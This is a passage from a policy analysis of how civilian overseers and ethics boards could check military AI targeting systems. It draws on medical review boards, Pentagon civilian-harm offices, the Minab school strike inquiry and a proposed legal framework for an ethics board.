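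Public opinion may also matter in law. The Martens clause, which dates from 1899 and now appears in Additional Protocol I, protects people in cases that no treaty covers, through principles including "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch has cited opposition to autonomous weapons as evidence that they violate the clause. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon illegal by itself. In eight of the nine countries surveyed, even the least popular use scored at or above the midpoint of the scale, which is weak evidence of a public conscience against it. The survey also left out the people who know these weapons best, including Ukrainians, who rely on AI drones for their defence, and people in Gaza and Iran, where armed forces have used AI to help choose what to bomb.

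## What gives an oversight body real effect

A rule that a person must choose each target achieves little unless someone outside the unit can check whether a person did. Civilian overseers and ethics boards can both help with this, but they have different strengths.

| | Civilian oversight | Ethics boards |
|---|---|---|
| **Power to stop a system** | Ministers can stop one at once, and legislatures can do it by law or by withholding money; courts rarely do | Usually none |
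| **Access to secrets** | Ministers can call for almost any file; legislators depend on what the ministry hands over | Depends on their terms: broad in France, very limited in Britain |
| **Timing** | Officials see a system early, legislators often after the purchase, and judges after the harm | Before the purchase, if anyone asks them |
| **Independence** | Strong for judges and opposition legislators, weak for officials whom the minister can dismiss | Usually weak, because the ministry or company picks the members |
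| **Expertise** | Strong on law and budgets, thin on machine learning | Strong on ethics, and sometimes on engineering or military practice |
| **Publicity** | Votes and most hearings are public; secret briefings are not | The minister or company usually decides what to publish |

Several real cases give some idea of how much each of these matters.

### Medical boards that can refuse

American medical research has ethics boards with a veto. Congress made them a legal requirement after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades and did not tell them what they had. Under federal rules, a study that receives federal money or tests a new drug normally cannot begin until an institutional review board approves it. The board can also demand changes or halt a study already under way. The hospital or university cannot override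 a rejection, though it can still block a study the board has approved.

The US government backs research ethics boards by threatening to withhold money. After a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001, federal officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days.

The boards are weaker on independence, because the institution appoints its own board or pays a commercial one. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office sent three commercial boards a fake study of a surgical gel. Two rejected it, but the third approved it unanimously, which shows that a board's veto does little good if its members don't read carefully.

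These boards would also need large changes to suit AI weapons. Under federal rules, they are not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so a board could approve a harmless experiment on image recognition without asking whether the results will guide missiles. The rules also exclude authorised operational work for defence and intelligence. People living beside a target cannot refuse to take part, as medical volunteers can.

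### The proposal for a veto over military uses

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want universities, research funders and online repositories to hold vetoes over military uses of AI. They argue that ethics statements and impact assessments produce warnings but give nobody the authority to act on them. A committee could block the transfer or deployment of research on grounds set in advance, such as "credible military integration" or a breach of international law. Members of communities the technology might harm would vote, researchers could appeal, and nobody could punish the committee for refusing. Universities could write these terms into their licences, and funders could write them into their grants, without a new treaty.

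The paper uses a small mathematical model to explain why ethics reviews fail without a veto. In the model, responsibility passes along a chain of six organisations. With the paper's default values, the chance that they all coordinate is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77%. Each bears a sixth of the responsibility, so about 13% of it is enforceable (77% divided by six). Competition for military money then pushes each organisation's restraint down to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. As a result, even complete ethics paperwork prevents about 2% of the harm in the model (13% multiplied by 0.15).

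The model assumes that when the organisations have a veto, enforceability is 100% and restraint matches the level the veto requires. A strict veto prevents all the harm in the model only because of these assumptions.

The paper's real evidence comes from nuclear inspections, export controls and medical boards. Sahoo and colleagues credit the nuclear regime with holding the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, when some forecasts were for 20 or 30 by the 1980s. They also say medical boards have "demonstrably" reduced harm. This is plausible, but they compare research before and after the boards existed, and changes in lawsuits and medical attitudes over the same years could also explain the reduction. In all three cases, governments can also punish violators, which a university committee cannot do.

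A veto in universities would also miss most of the AI that armed forces now use, because they buy it from companies. The proposed grounds for a veto are too broad, since "credible military integration" would cover software that finds buried mines. It is unclear whose vote should count, because the communities affected by Ukraine's drones include Ukrainians who want more of them.

The proposal's most useful idea is that someone with authority should review a system while it is still easy to change, using criteria everyone knows in advance. This could also work inside a defence ministry, but only if reviewers can refuse approval without losing their jobs or their staff.

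### Offices that the defence secretary controls

The Pentagon's offices for preventing civilian harm had little protection of this kind. In 2022, after press reports of botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted a plan with more than 100 actions over four years, according to Just Security. Regional commands received staff to study where civilians were and to assess reports of harm, with support from a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress wrote into law.

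The civilian protection staff had expertise and took part in the planning before an attack, but they could not block a strike, and the defence secretary controlled their jobs. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Hegseth asked top commanders in 2025 whether to cut the program, and that he cut it even though all of them wanted to keep it intact. According to an October letter from House Democrats (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026), the number of these staff at Central Command has reportedly fallen from more than ten to one. The Center has gone from more than thirty people to seven.

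The law did not prevent any of this. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that officials had made progress on the plan until 2025 but then effectively began shutting down parts of it, possibly in breach of federal law. At a hearing described in Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told an Army leader, "You are in violation of the law right now". Months later, the Center still had only seven people.

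A legal duty to publish proved more durable. The law requires an annual public report on the Center, and officials produced one for fiscal 2025 while the Center was shrinking. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) puts the cost of preparing it at about $2,450, too little to pay for much investigation. Bad publicity may have had more effect. By August 2026, after heavy criticism, the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the program.

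*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials said the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. They know the work well, but nobody can compare the war in Iran with the same war fought with a full staff. The cuts more clearly limited what the military could find out afterwards. The military stopped funding a database of civilian harm. The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day the inspector general's findings came out, the commander of the war said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work.

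Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that who decides, a human or a machine, matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

The Pentagon's operational testing office has more legal power. Congress created it in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. A major weapon cannot go into full-rate production until the office has reported on realistic tests. This requirement helped delay full-rate production of the F-35 fighter from 2019 to March 2024, but the Pentagon kept buying the aircraft under low-rate production, and Lockheed Martin had built about 1,000 by then. The office can report that a weapon works badly, but it cannot stop the Pentagon from buying it.

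In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The Arms Control Association notes that the two-thirds budget cut proposed for 2027 would come just as the Senate committee's bill gives the office new duties. If Congress approves the cut, the office would keep its legal powers but have far fewer people to use them. It is too early to know what a smaller office would miss.

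### What Congress learned about the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US military investigators soon concluded that American forces were probably responsible.

On 12 March, 121 members of the House asked Hegseth whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and if so whether "a human" had verified it. They gave him eight days to reply (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Air Force Times reports that 46 Senate Democrats had sent a similar request days earlier. The Pentagon's reply to the House members did not answer the question, saying only that an officer from outside Central Command was investigating and that Congress would receive the results when the investigation was complete.

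The findings on the Iran school strike reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official there blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. In July more than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account within a week, and the Pentagon answered that the investigation was "ongoing" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still secret in late November, nearly nine months after the strike. The military published its investigation of the 2015 Kunduz hospital attack less than seven months after that attack.

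Journalists found out more than Congress did about the strike on a school in Iran. Officials told *The New York Times* that investigators had looked at AI but thought new technology an unlikely cause (report reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). According to The Decoder, the *Los Angeles Times* found that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who worked from outdated information. O'Connor, however, lists over-reliance on AI among the causes other reports have given.

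Both accounts may be true. The software could have passed on an old label without creating the mistake, and staff could have trusted the label because it came from the software. Only the Pentagon's records can show whether this happened.

The members who wrote these letters were in the minority, so they could ask for the records but not compel the Pentagon to produce them. A committee can normally issue a subpoena only if its chair or a majority agrees. In late March all the Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee had to ask its Republican chair even for a public hearing on the war, according to Exchange Monitor's *HASC Dems call for public hearing on Iran military campaign*. The case is therefore little evidence of what a determined majority could obtain. In September witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio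 (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Ethics boards with the terms of France's or Britain's would probably have learned even less about Minab.

### One program from purchase to first use

Suppose the Pentagon buys a program that searches satellite images, intercepted calls and old intelligence files, and recommends buildings to strike. An officer approves each target. Suppose the Pentagon also has an ethics board with the powers of France's committee.

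| | Civilian overseers | Ethics board |
|---|---|---|
| **January: a command asks for the program** | Pentagon officials ask about cost and need, and can refuse. Congress probably doesn't know about it. | If it hears of the request, it can ask what the program must never recommend. It cannot stop the purchase. |
| **April: the Pentagon signs a contract** | Congressional staff may spot a line in the budget request and ask who will use the program. Congress can withhold the money if it acts in time. | It can ask where the training data came from and which errors the supplier has measured. It can advise delay. |
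| **September: tests** | The testing office can ask how often the program is wrong and how often officers notice. The defence secretary can cancel it. | It can ask whether the error rate is acceptable, and advise against using the program. |
| **December: first use** | The secretary can halt it at any time. Congress may learn of it from a briefing or the press, and a court would almost certainly decline a case. | It may not examine the operation. |

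The senior review under Directive 3000.09 would not apply, because an officer approves each target. The program could therefore be used before anyone outside the Pentagon has examined it closely.

Problems are easiest to fix in January. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". An ethics board could suggest then that the program compare each building with recent images and current maps of schools. Adding this check in December would mean changing software that officers already use in a war.

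Suppose the September tests find that 2% of the recommended buildings are civilian, and that officers catch half of these mistakes. If officers review 1,000 recommendations a day, they will approve about ten strikes on civilian buildings daily. The testing office can measure this. The board can ask how that number compares with targeting without the program, and whether any military gain justifies it. Congress can set a limit that the Pentagon has to obey, but members of Congress may never see the figure unless someone tells them to ask for it.

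### Giving a board a basis in law

An ethics board's approval weakens civilian oversight when a minister uses it as a reason to tell legislators less. In the invented example, the board and Congress would be more effective working together, because the board sees the program early and Congress can stop it.

A law could require the Pentagon to show the board any program that recommends targets, before signing a contract and again before first use. Members with security clearances would see the test results. The board would publish an unclassified opinion within a fixed time. The secretary could still go ahead, but only after giving the defence committees written reasons. The civilian-harm offices have shrunk, which suggests that the law should also guarantee a minimum staff.

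The United States already has a similar board for surveillance, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The Senate confirms its five members, who can see classified files and must publish as much as secrecy allows. In January 2014 it reported that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis and had done little to stop terrorism. Congress ended the collection in 2015. The board was not solely responsible for this, since it took up the subject only after Edward Snowden leaked documents about it in 2013, but it gave legislators a detailed public account of a secret program run by part of the Pentagon.

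A president can easily disable a board like that one. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Congress could better protect a weapons board by placing it in the legislative branch, beside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves for 15 years and whom only Congress can remove. Such a board probably could not veto weapons, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove. In the United States, then, a board that only advises may be easier to protect than one that can block a weapon.

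Any of these designs would add delay, and a 60-day review would not fit Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new AI models. For urgent cases, Congress could let the secretary use a program first and send an explanation within 30 days, as it already does when the Pentagon waives the review of an autonomous weapon.
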